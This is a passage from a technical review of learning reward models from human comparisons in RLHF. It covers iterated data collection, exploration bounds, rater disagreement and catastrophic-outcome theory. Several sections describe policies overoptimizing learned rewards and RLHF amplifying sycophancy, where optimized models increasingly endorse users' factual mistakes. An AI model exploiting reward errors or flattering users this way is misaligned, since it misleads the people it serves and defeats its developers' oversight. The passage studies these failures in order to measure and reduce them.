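Suppose again that 1 in 400 of the base policy's outputs is worthless but has the highest learned reward. If labellers compare 100 pairs from the base policy, they have a 61% chance of seeing none of these outputs. Best-of-100 returns one 22% of the time, so 100 pairs of its outputs contain about 44 of them. Optimization makes the learned reward's errors more common in the outputs, so labellers need fewer comparisons to find them.

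The coverage coefficient C compares a policy with the labelled outputs, so it returns to 1 when the labelled outputs come from that policy. Suppose a developer wants to make some outputs 10,000 times as likely as under the base policy. C can reach 10,000 in a single pass, but it stays at or below 10 in each of four rounds that start with fresh comparisons and multiply probabilities by at most 10. Keeping the worst-case error at a given level takes a number of comparisons proportional to C, so the four rounds need 4 × 10 units of data, compared with 10,000 for the single pass. If the errors of the four rounds add up, each round has to be four times as accurate, which takes 16 times the data and raises the total to 640 units, still far below 10,000.

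Density ratios in real training can be much larger. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite an RLHF run in which the average ratio exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. They conclude that a developer is unlikely to learn the best policy from comparisons collected in advance.

Fresh comparisons cover the current policy's outputs but not those of the next policy, which is optimized against the refitted reward. That reward may have new errors on outputs the comparisons don't cover, so each round of optimization has to be short.

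### A formula for k rounds

Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated rounds should gain from the curve they had fitted to reinforcement learning, R = d × (α − β × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Divide the distance d into k rounds of length d/k, each with a newly fitted reward. One round gains (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

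At a given distance, k rounds therefore yield β × d × log k more true reward than one round. The α term stays the same. Gao and colleagues attribute that term to errors such as random noise, which somewhat reduce true reward at any distance.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. Because d is the square root of KL, adding distances makes KL grow quickly, so four rounds that each cover 1 nat end at 16 nats.

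The formula also implies that the peak moves out to k times the distance and becomes k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the largest possible gain. If every round used the same number of comparisons, the peak would rise in proportion to the total n, whereas Aouad and colleagues found that with a single round it rises only about as fast as √log n. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely. The fitted curve overstates the gain from very short rounds because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance, and they left testing it to others.

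### Four rounds in an experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then fitted a 70-million-parameter reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They varied three choices and repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

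| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward | latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | all rounds gave the highest gold reward |
| Reward to optimize | latest, average of all rounds, minimum of all rounds, or one model with averaged weights | averaging gave no clear gain over the latest |
| Starting policy for each round | base policy, latest policy, or a blend | base policy was the most reliable |

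In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, every method of combining comparisons kept it positive even at high KL, as long as training restarted from the base policy. Using all comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats. The improvement shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design.

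When Wolf and colleagues trained the reward on comparisons from all rounds, the fourth-round reward used 4,000 comparisons and the first-round reward used 1,000, so part of the gain may come from more data rather than fresher data. They did not test 4,000 comparisons of the base policy's outputs. But training the reward on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, which suggests that comparisons of fresh outputs help more than the same number of comparisons of old ones.

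When each round started from the latest policy, later rounds could not repair a policy that had overoptimized, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

These results only partly agree with the formula of Gao and colleagues. At a fixed distance, log k implies diminishing returns, with the second round adding 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The experiment showed a similar slowdown. However, the formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, and that design did worst. The best design returned to the base policy every round, so the distances did not accumulate, and the benefit came from a better reward. The test also put continuing at a disadvantage, because each round ran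 well into overoptimization.

Continuing to train the current policy can work if the rounds are much shorter. Asghari and colleagues, whose online method needed less than a tenth as many comparisons as the conventional one, update both the reward and the policy after every 64 comparisons and never return to the base policy. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed after some number of updates. Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each output in a pair, which is otherwise the output's predicted chance of winning minus one half. The two signals would cancel without the constant, so adding it makes training raise the probability of sampled outputs slightly on balance. This presumably stops the policy from drifting towards text that nobody has compared.

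They also project that one million comparisons collected online would do as well as a billion collected in advance. This projection extends the conventional method's curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used and assumes that the win rate eventually approaches 100%. The thousandfold saving is a guess, unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured with simulated labels.

### What the guarantees require

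Online learning raises the problem of exploration, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines as deciding which comparisons to collect to reduce uncertainty most effectively. Theorists disagree about how much deliberate exploration online learning needs.

**Sampling from the current policy may be enough.** *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses a loop that draws both outputs from the latest policy and trains it by direct preference optimization. The first batch narrows down where the best KL-regularized policy can lie. Every policy in the remaining region covers that best policy better than the base policy does, so the next batch is more informative and the region shrinks again. To come within ε of the best policy, the loop needs a number of comparisons of order

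C × log(1/ε),

whereas any method that samples only from the base policy needs at least order C/ε² in the worst case. For C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 23,000 against 1 million, ignoring constants.

The first count cannot hold for arbitrarily small ε, since estimating even one margin to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² votes. It is better read as the number of comparisons needed because of poor coverage. The loop also needs a first batch of roughly C comparisons before improvement starts. If good outputs are so rare that the first batch contains none, sampling from the current policy does not help.

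**A KL penalty can replace exploration.** *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) studies the objective that most developers use, average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function makes each output at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the base policy does. This limits how poorly the base policy's samples can cover the best policy's outputs, even before anyone collects a comparison.

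The penalty also makes regret fall faster as the number of comparisons, n, grows. The objective is flat near the best policy, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of that error. The squared error falls as 1/n, and so does the regret. Halving the tolerated regret therefore takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. In the online version, the total regret over T comparisons grows as log T instead of √T. The algorithm optimizes the latest point estimate of the reward, and labellers compare one output from the resulting policy with one from the base policy.

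Earlier methods relied on optimism, which, unlike pessimism, favours outputs that might turn out to be good. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already reached the log T rate without assuming good coverage. In simulations with only six possible outputs, Wu and colleagues found that optimism did slightly better than their simpler method, though both had the same rate.

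Dropping optimism greatly increases the number of comparisons needed when the penalty is weak. For comparisons of the base policy's outputs, the paper's bound on n contains the factor (6/β) × e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 for β = 1 and 79 billion for β = 0.1.

If a policy's regret in the penalized objective is at most ε, its true reward is at most ε below the base policy's, because the base policy's penalty is zero. But to come close to the highest true reward, a developer has to make β small, and the exponential factor then outweighs the faster rate.

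**The number of human judgments need not grow in proportion to the number of samples.** A reinforcement learner may draw millions of outputs, far more than people could label. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* describes an interface between the learner and the labellers that keeps every reward function compatible with the comparisons so far. When the learner needs the reward of an output, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same margin for it over one fixed reference output. If they do, the interface returns that margin without consulting the labellers. If they don't, labellers compare the output with the reference many times, and the interface discards the functions that don't fit the results.

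The number of comparisons then depends on the reward class through its eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of outputs in which each can still surprise someone who nearly knows the rewards of all the earlier ones. For a linear reward, it is about the number of features d. The count is of order

d² / (α²g²),

where α is now the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible margins and g is the reward error that the learner can tolerate. With d = 100, α = 0.2 and g = 0.1, this comes to 25 million, whether the learner draws a billion outputs or a trillion. A count that does not grow can still be very large.

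This method relies entirely on the reinforcement learner for exploration, so the learner must already be able to find good outputs when given accurate rewards. The link between margins and votes must also be known. The paper proves that if it is unknown, comparisons may not be enough to identify the best policy, even when only two links are possible.

**Preferences without a reward need the most exploration.** A group of labellers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no reward function can describe their preferences. Ye and colleagues look instead for a policy that no other policy beats by more than ε, leaving aside a KL penalty. In each round, one policy does as well as possible under the current estimate of the preferences. A second policy, the enhancer, produces the outputs whose comparisons with the first policy's outputs are most uncertain. Labellers then compare the two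 policies' outputs.

Their theorem requires T rounds of 18T × log(2TM/δ)/ε² comparisons each, where T is at least twice a version of the eluder dimension and M is the number of candidate preference functions. If the dimension is 10, M is about 600,000, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05 (95% confidence), this comes to 20 rounds of 720,000 comparisons, or 14.4 million in total. The theorem guarantees only that one of the 20 policies is good, so the developer needs further comparisons to find out which.

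Nobody can compute the enhancer exactly for a language model, so Ye and colleagues used the best of four outputs from the main policy instead. They ran three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round they refitted the preferences to all the data so far and restarted from the base policy, the same choices that did best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. As judged by the model that supplied the labels, the final policy won 78% of the time against the policy trained on comparisons collected in advance. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the other policy. Picking the best of four takes extra judgments, so the two policies may not have needed the same amount of labelling.

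### Choosing which outputs to compare

Some pairs of fresh outputs are hardly worth labelling. Asghari and colleagues draw 16 outputs for each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. They keep 100 versions of the reward model's final layers, each with different random initial weights, and send labellers the pair on which the versions' predicted win probabilities vary most.

A pair is informative when the versions' predictions differ, not merely when they are near 50%. If every version predicts 50%, the variance is zero, and one more vote would add little. If half predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a vote rules out many versions. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."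 In the four-output example, labellers following this rule would return to outputs 2 and 3, the pair with only one vote. The rule serves the same purpose as the adaptive methods for ranking a fixed list, but here the list changes as the policy does.

Developers can also pair the best of N outputs with another output. This widens margins but weakens connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link outputs together. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted margin grows in proportion to N, while their bounds on connectivity shrink exponentially, apart from a small residual term.

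In their synthetic experiment, a large N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. They found no such reversal with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

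Whether that is a fourfold saving in labels depends on how one counts. Pukdee and colleagues count finding the best of N as log₂N pairwise decisions, or four for N = 16. But a knockout tournament among 16 has four rounds and takes 15 decisions. Counting all 15, the smaller dataset required about 30,700 decisions and the larger one 8,192. A large N saves human effort only if a person can pick the best of 16 with less effort than four ordinary comparisons take, which is plausible for pictures and doubtful for long answers.

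They also changed which outputs entered the pairs. The fitted margin between two outputs grows faster when more of the sampled outputs fall between them in quality. Adding low-scoring outputs improved accuracy at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, while adding high-scoring outputs reduced it substantially. As a policy improves, it produces fewer mediocre outputs, so training only on fresh comparisons might make the learned reward worse at this distinction, which is another reason to keep the old comparisons.

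### Fresh labels as a check

Labellers can also compare the new policy's outputs with those of the base policy, or of the last policy known to be good, to find out whether optimization has gone too far. If the two policies are equally good, the win rate is 50%. To detect a fall to 45% with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785

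comparisons, each on a different prompt. Detecting a fall to 49% takes 25 times as many, or about 19,600. These numbers do not depend on the number of features, on coverage or on the KL divergence, because the developer is judging one finished policy instead of searching among many. The check is therefore far cheaper than the guarantees that would make it unnecessary.

Fresh comparisons lose this advantage when the developer uses them to choose among policies. Suppose 20 saved policies are equally good and 1,000 people vote on each. The policy with the best score will appear about 3 percentage points better than it is. Testing all 20 while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% takes about 1,500 comparisons per policy. Choosing with one set of prompts and running the final check on another needs fewer comparisons. Asghari and colleagues do this with two sets of 1,000 prompts. They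 also average the simulated labeller's exact probabilities, which removes the noise of individual votes, but a developer who relies on human labellers can't do that.

Rare failures may not show up in an average win rate. Labellers can look for them by judging single outputs as acceptable or not. If the failure rate is p, then m independent outputs contain no failures with probability (1 − p)^m, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/m. Finding no failures in 300 outputs therefore supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and finding none in 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. The result holds only for that policy and for prompts like those in the audit, so further optimization requires a new audit.

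### Cheaper warnings

A developer who wants a warning without new labels can fit several rewards and look for outputs on which they disagree. This works when the errors come from a shortage of comparisons. In the four-output example, suppose the developer fits each reward to a random resample of the data. About 37% of the resamples leave out the only comparison about invented sources. The rewards fitted to those resamples have no evidence about invented sources, so they will usually disagree with the others about outputs 1 and 2. But if longer answers won throughout the data, all the rewards may favour length, and their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

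Wolf and colleagues optimized against such an ensemble, combining the rewards from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per reward, the average did no better than the latest reward alone. With 160 million, both the average and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to but did not beat the best design, which fits one reward to all comparisons. They did not test whether disagreement among the rewards would have predicted the fall in gold reward.

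Another easily obtained signal is accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that rewards with equal held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, but in the 2026 experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the more accurate judges usually led to a lower peak. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes how developers refitted their reward models as each new batch of comparisons arrived. Accuracy rose consistently on the newest batch but hardly changed on earlier ones. Testing only on old comparisons would therefore have shown almost no difference between a reward model refitted to the current outputs and one that was not.

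Wolf and colleagues found that average scores can mislead in a similar way. Over the rounds, the average learned reward came closer to the average gold reward, but at high KL the two score distributions still moved apart.

Accuracy on the new policy's own outputs is more informative, and the developer can measure it without collecting extra comparisons by scoring each fresh batch with the old reward before refitting. About 170 comparisons are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% with 80% probability. Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean the reward has failed, because an improved policy's outputs may be closer in quality and so harder to rank. The developer can check for this by comparing the measured accuracy with the accuracy that the learned margins imply. If the margins imply 75% but labellers agree with the reward only 60% of the time, the reward is overconfident about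 the new policy's outputs.

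## Which errors remain however many comparisons are collected?

New comparisons correct errors that come from missing data, but not errors in the judgments themselves or in the kind of function the developer fits to them. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The fitted margin between them should be 0 but approaches log(55/45), or about 0.2. Its standard error is about 2/√n, which is 0.2 after 100 comparisons of this pair and 0.02 after 10,000. By then nearly all of the error is bias, and further comparisons would make the developer more certain of the estimate without moving it closer to 0.

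### A lower bound with a term that stays

Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that contains both kinds of error. For rewards between 0 and R, every learning method has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least

(1/48) × (√(Cε) + R × √(Cd/n)).

C is the coverage coefficient, and the fitted class contains 2^d functions, so d measures its flexibility. ε is the mean squared error of the best function in the class over the labelled outputs. The bound holds when n is at least Cd and ε is at most R²/(32C).

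In this theorem, n counts numerical scores of single outputs, not comparisons. The bound still applies if the developer converts pairs of these scores into comparisons, because the conversion adds no information.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. C multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect which is larger. With R = 1, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.0025, the first term is larger once n exceeds 400,000.

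The proof shows why poor coverage enlarges the first term. On half of the prompts, every function in the class gives both available outputs a reward of 0.5. One output is worth 0.5. The other makes up only a share 1/C of the labelled outputs, and it is better or worse by a fixed gap. Because this output is rare, it adds little to the average squared error, so ε = gap²/(2C) and the gap is √(2Cε). For C = 8 and ε = 0.0025, the root-mean-square error is only 0.05, but the gap is 0.2. A policy can return the rare output every time, and the learned reward is then off by the full gap on these prompts. A policy that guesses which output is better loses 0.05 in reward on average. Coverage similarly multiplies the second term, because only about n/C of the scores concern the rare outputs.

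The rare output's scores could in principle show which output is better. Lee and colleagues prevent this by letting the number of such prompts grow with n. In the example there are about 0.11n of them, and the rare output receives fewer than one score per prompt on average. With a fixed list of prompts, a method not restricted to the fitted class would eventually learn which output is better. A language model keeps receiving new prompts, so the growing list is more realistic.

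If the class of reward functions is too narrow, the learned reward can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Suppose the reward is a fixed weight times the number of words, and every rater ranks a 1,000-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer third. The longest answer wins both of its comparisons by a wide difference in length, so the fitted weight is positive and the 200-word answer scores above the 100-word one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that linear rewards can fail in this way under the logistic loss and many others, even if the developer knows every rater's full preferences.

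Skipping the learned reward may help in some cases. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* finds that when the true reward is not linear, the error bound for RLHF with a linear reward contains a constant that more data cannot reduce. For direct preference optimization, adjusting β makes the corresponding term vanish, assuming the policy class contains the best KL-regularized policy.

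### When fitting differences removes the error

Some of the error in ε is harmless because it is the same for every output of a prompt. Lee and colleagues compare a pointwise loss, which fits numerical scores, with a pairwise loss, which fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. An error that depends only on the prompt cancels in those differences.

Suppose long answers score 0.75 on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones, and short answers score 0.125 higher on both. The fitted function depends on length but not on difficulty. Easy and hard prompts have equally many labelled answers, but three quarters of the answers to easy prompts are long and three quarters of those to hard prompts are short. Long answers then average 0.56 and short ones 0.31, so fitting with the pointwise loss ranks long answers higher at every n. With noise-free scores, fitting with the pairwise loss gives the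 right order as soon as one prompt has a score for each kind of answer.

Lee and colleagues also tested both losses on features from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using scores from three reward models. Once each of the 800 training prompts had at least 64 scored answers, the pairwise loss gave lower regret than the pointwise loss for all three. At 512 answers per prompt, its regret was 9.7% to 24% lower. The pointwise loss can do better when the class fits well and the outputs that matter rarely occur for the same prompt. Neither loss removes an error that varies between answers to the same prompt, the kind used in the lower bound.

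### Preferences that no Bradley-Terry model fits

A learned reward places all outputs on a single scale, which cannot represent some preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

If the dataset contains every pair equally often, the three fitted rewards are equal, so the model predicts 50% for each pair, 17 percentage points from the truth. If the dataset leaves out comparisons of A with C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

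Pukdee and colleagues show that, in general, the expected logistic loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted reward therefore converges to the nearest Bradley-Terry model, and which model is nearest depends partly on the mix of pairs.

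The test used two sets of simulated preferences. The first set follows a Bradley-Terry model. The second does not follow any Bradley-Terry model, but the nearest one is the model that the first set follows. The table gives the average error in the predicted win probabilities, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Preferences that fit | Preferences that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
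| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

At 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were about equally close to the nearest model in both cases (root-mean-square errors of 0.10 and 0.07), so the difference of about 4 points comes from the preferences, not from a shortage of data. An error in the probabilities does not always change the order of the outputs, so it may do less harm to best-of-N than to KL-regularized training.

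Developers can sometimes anticipate from how they make the pairs that a Bradley-Terry model may not fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such a model exists if the chosen and rejected answers are independent given the prompt. They warn that it may not fit when someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues review, is an alternative that drops the single scale. It searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, much as the method of Ye and colleagues does. In the example with three groups, that policy returns A, B and C each a third of the time.

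### Raters who disagree for stable reasons

Raters often disagree for reasons beyond carelessness. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM study, in which the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries varied with the person and the context. A single learned reward has to combine these preferences, and the result depends on more than how many people hold each view.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with two groups of raters. Two raters prefer red to green and green to blue. Three raters prefer blue to red and red to green. If they compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.5 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0 for green. Red gets the highest reward even though three of the five raters prefer blue to red, because all five prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green.

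Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens because, with unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward function, the learned reward ranks outputs by their chance of beating one drawn at random from those that raters compare. Voting theorists call this chance the Borda score. It favours broadly acceptable outputs, and red may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

The winner depends on which pairs the developer shows raters. If raters never see green, blue comes first. If red and blue appear equally often, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than a fifth of the compared outputs. A language model that writes many paraphrases of the green answer could change the winner even if no rater changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that gives less weight to outputs with many near-duplicates. This loss provably limits the effect, but the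 developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

A single reward also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by a margin of 1, and 30% prefer B by a margin of 5. A wins 51% of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A slightly ahead, even though the average true reward is 0.8 higher for B. The size of the strong preference has little effect because the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat at large margins.

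Theorists measure the possible loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the chosen policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion when each rater gives one comparison. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies differences in reward by a large factor, this distortion is about half that factor. RLHF has higher distortion, with no upper limit if the developer does not draw the compared pairs independently from one distribution. These worst-case results do not show how much average reward real systems lose.

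### Judgments that lean the same way

Raters may also agree with each other and be wrong. They may favour longer answers, answers that agree with the user, or confident answers whose mistakes they cannot detect. If 60% choose a persuasive false answer over a correct one, the fitted margin converges to 0.41 in favour of the false answer.

The best recent measurements concern agreement with the user. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an earlier analysis of human preference data found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether learned rewards have the same tendency. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorse the mistake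 and 64 that correct it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

As N grew, best-of-N sampling endorsed the mistake more often on prompts where endorsement scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. After reinforcement learning, the policy endorsed mistakes more often overall than it had before.

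The solution for KL-regularized training shows how a small bias becomes a large one. The odds of an agreeing answer over a correcting one change by the factor

(average of exp(r̂/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r̂/β) over correcting answers),

where both averages are over the base policy's outputs. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user's mistake half the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The learned gap is then 0.2. If nothing else affects the score, the policy agrees 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05.

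The bias grows more slowly when answers also differ in other ways that the reward measures. If the scores of both kinds of answer are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then with the same gap of 0.2, best-of-1,000 picks an agreeing answer about 66% of the time. Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers score better on average.

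### What the proposed remedies have been shown to fix

**Penalties for a known bias.** Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops optimization from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts a penalty from every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a mistake. In the example with a gap of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 returns the rate to 50%. They did not test the correction in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

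Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork-V2 reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer open-ended factual questions less accurately. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

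Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of outputs cannot reveal such a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can give identical results on that set, even if the tester knows the true reward of every output in it. The tester has to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and then measure several features of its outputs, such as length, confidence and correctness. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods, and none came with enough evidence of this kind to show that it had worked.

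*Hidden Consensus* cites work in which the raters' demographics and the handling of their disagreements changed a model's behaviour. A broader group of raters can therefore correct for missing views, but not for a bias that all groups share. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. If they are right, having someone else judge the answers would be a simple remedy, but they have not tested it.

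Raters who have search engines or other tools can check claims instead of judging them by how convincing they sound. Such checking raised benchmark scores in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, but those scores do not show whether it removes the advantage of persuasive errors.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. It can keep length or agreement from counting directly, but outputs may still score well for some other feature that correlates with quality. The framework of Lamparth and colleagues covers rubric scores as well as rewards learned from comparisons, so developers also have to check outputs optimized against a rubric.

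More informative labels have the strongest theoretical support, mainly as a remedy for disagreement among raters. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of answers that splits the votes evenly. Every rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or all may consider the answers tied but have to pick one. Anonymous either-or votes look the same in all three cases, however many are collected.

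Asking the same person twice distinguishes a firm split from random choices and forced ties. With a firm split, two raters disagree half the time, but each rater gives the same answer both times. In the other two cases, people disagree with themselves as often as with others. Letting raters abstain then distinguishes forced ties from random choices.

The developer needs to know which case applies because each calls for a different response: averaging out the noise, adapting the model to different users, or asking for more information. The guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues can require about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated votes and 960 votes with an option to abstain for a single pair, at 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 of each other kind were enough, but even that many is practical only for a sample of pairs.

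Other additions reveal more about the raters as a group. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, collecting two comparisons per rater instead of one can identify how preferences are distributed across the population. In a related model, asking for the best of three outputs does nearly the same. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a rater's response time to measure how strong the preference is. For linear rewards, its estimate converges to the raters' average preference, which votes alone cannot identify. In the example where 30% strongly prefer B, quick votes for B and slower ones for A could show that B has the higher average reward. However, if raters quickly choose a persuasive false answer, their response times make the error look like a strong preference.

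## How many comparisons would rule out a catastrophic outcome?

Extremely bad but very rare outputs barely change average reward or win rate. Suppose one in a million of the base policy's outputs is catastrophic. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 outputs, so it has an 18% chance of including a catastrophic one. If the learned reward happens to score catastrophic outputs above all others, best-of-10,000 sampling returns one whenever it draws one, which happens for about 1% of prompts. Over a million prompts, the base policy produces about one catastrophic output and the optimized policy about 10,000.

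It takes about 1.5 million comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such output. The label then shows only that the output lost, not how bad it is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an output 5 units worse than its rival loses 99.3% of the time, and one 1,000 units worse loses every time. Telling these two cases apart with 95% confidence takes about 450 losses in a row. To weigh a small risk of catastrophe against ordinary gains, an agent needs to know how bad the output is as well as how it ranks.

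*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes a similar point about prompts. A model that will answer a million queries must handle the one-in-a-million query, which a test set may not contain. The paper's method scores each test query by how likely it is to elicit the harmful behaviour, fits a straight line to the tail formed by the ten highest scores, and extends the line to rarer queries. Like an audit of the final policy, this method examines a finished model, and it works only if the tail keeps the same shape for rarer queries.

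Small risks also accumulate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) distinguishes the average chance of catastrophe per decision from the total chance. If the risk averages 1/√T over T decisions, the average goes to zero as T grows, which is all that most learning guarantees establish. But the risks add up to √T, or 1,000 for a million decisions, so a catastrophe is practically certain.

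### A reward that is wrong in one place

A single error in a learned reward can lead an agent that fully optimizes it to the worst possible outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction that has two switches and so four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. If a learned reward gives the first three settings their correct values but gives the crash 1.0, an agent that maximizes it will always cause the crash.

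For any finite list of outcomes, one wrong score is provably enough to lead to the worst outcome, as long as people's values differ and no outcome already has the top score. When outcomes vary continuously, for any tolerance and error rate above zero, however small, some learned reward meets both limits and still leads to the worst outcome. That learned reward follows the true reward closely except for a narrow spike at the worst outcome.

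A learned reward can also include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly. In another of their examples, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

These proofs show that catastrophic rewards exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say the spiked reward is not natural, and that estimating its probability would require a prior over the rewards that training produces.

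### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) gives the minimum amount of information needed to rule out a catastrophic outcome, rather than an existence proof. It concerns an agent capable enough to fully maximize a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

The paper counts average performance below a safety threshold s as catastrophic, and uses two baselines to limit where s can lie. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. The best average true reward of any such policy is the contemporary value. The second baseline is an uninformed reward, which also contains no such information. A capable agent that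 knows its environment and maximizes this reward may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The best average true reward from maximizing any uninformed reward is the primordial value. The threshold s can lie anywhere from the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, written ε below, up to the contemporary value.

Marklund and colleagues later dropped the second baseline. This does not undermine the theorem, because under its conditions every uninformed reward leads, on average, to the value of a randomly chosen outcome.

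The mutual information I between the learned reward and the true reward measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the designer's preferences reach the learned reward only through a message of k bits, then k is at least I. If the message's length can vary, its average length can be less than I, but by at most about 21 bits when I is a million.

Write a for the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The theorem states that a safe learned reward must satisfy

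I ≥ (1/a) × [s log₂(s/ε) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − ε))].

It has the following conditions:

- The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest average learned reward.
- Given the true reward, the learned reward is independent of the environment, so nobody adjusts it to what turns out to be possible.
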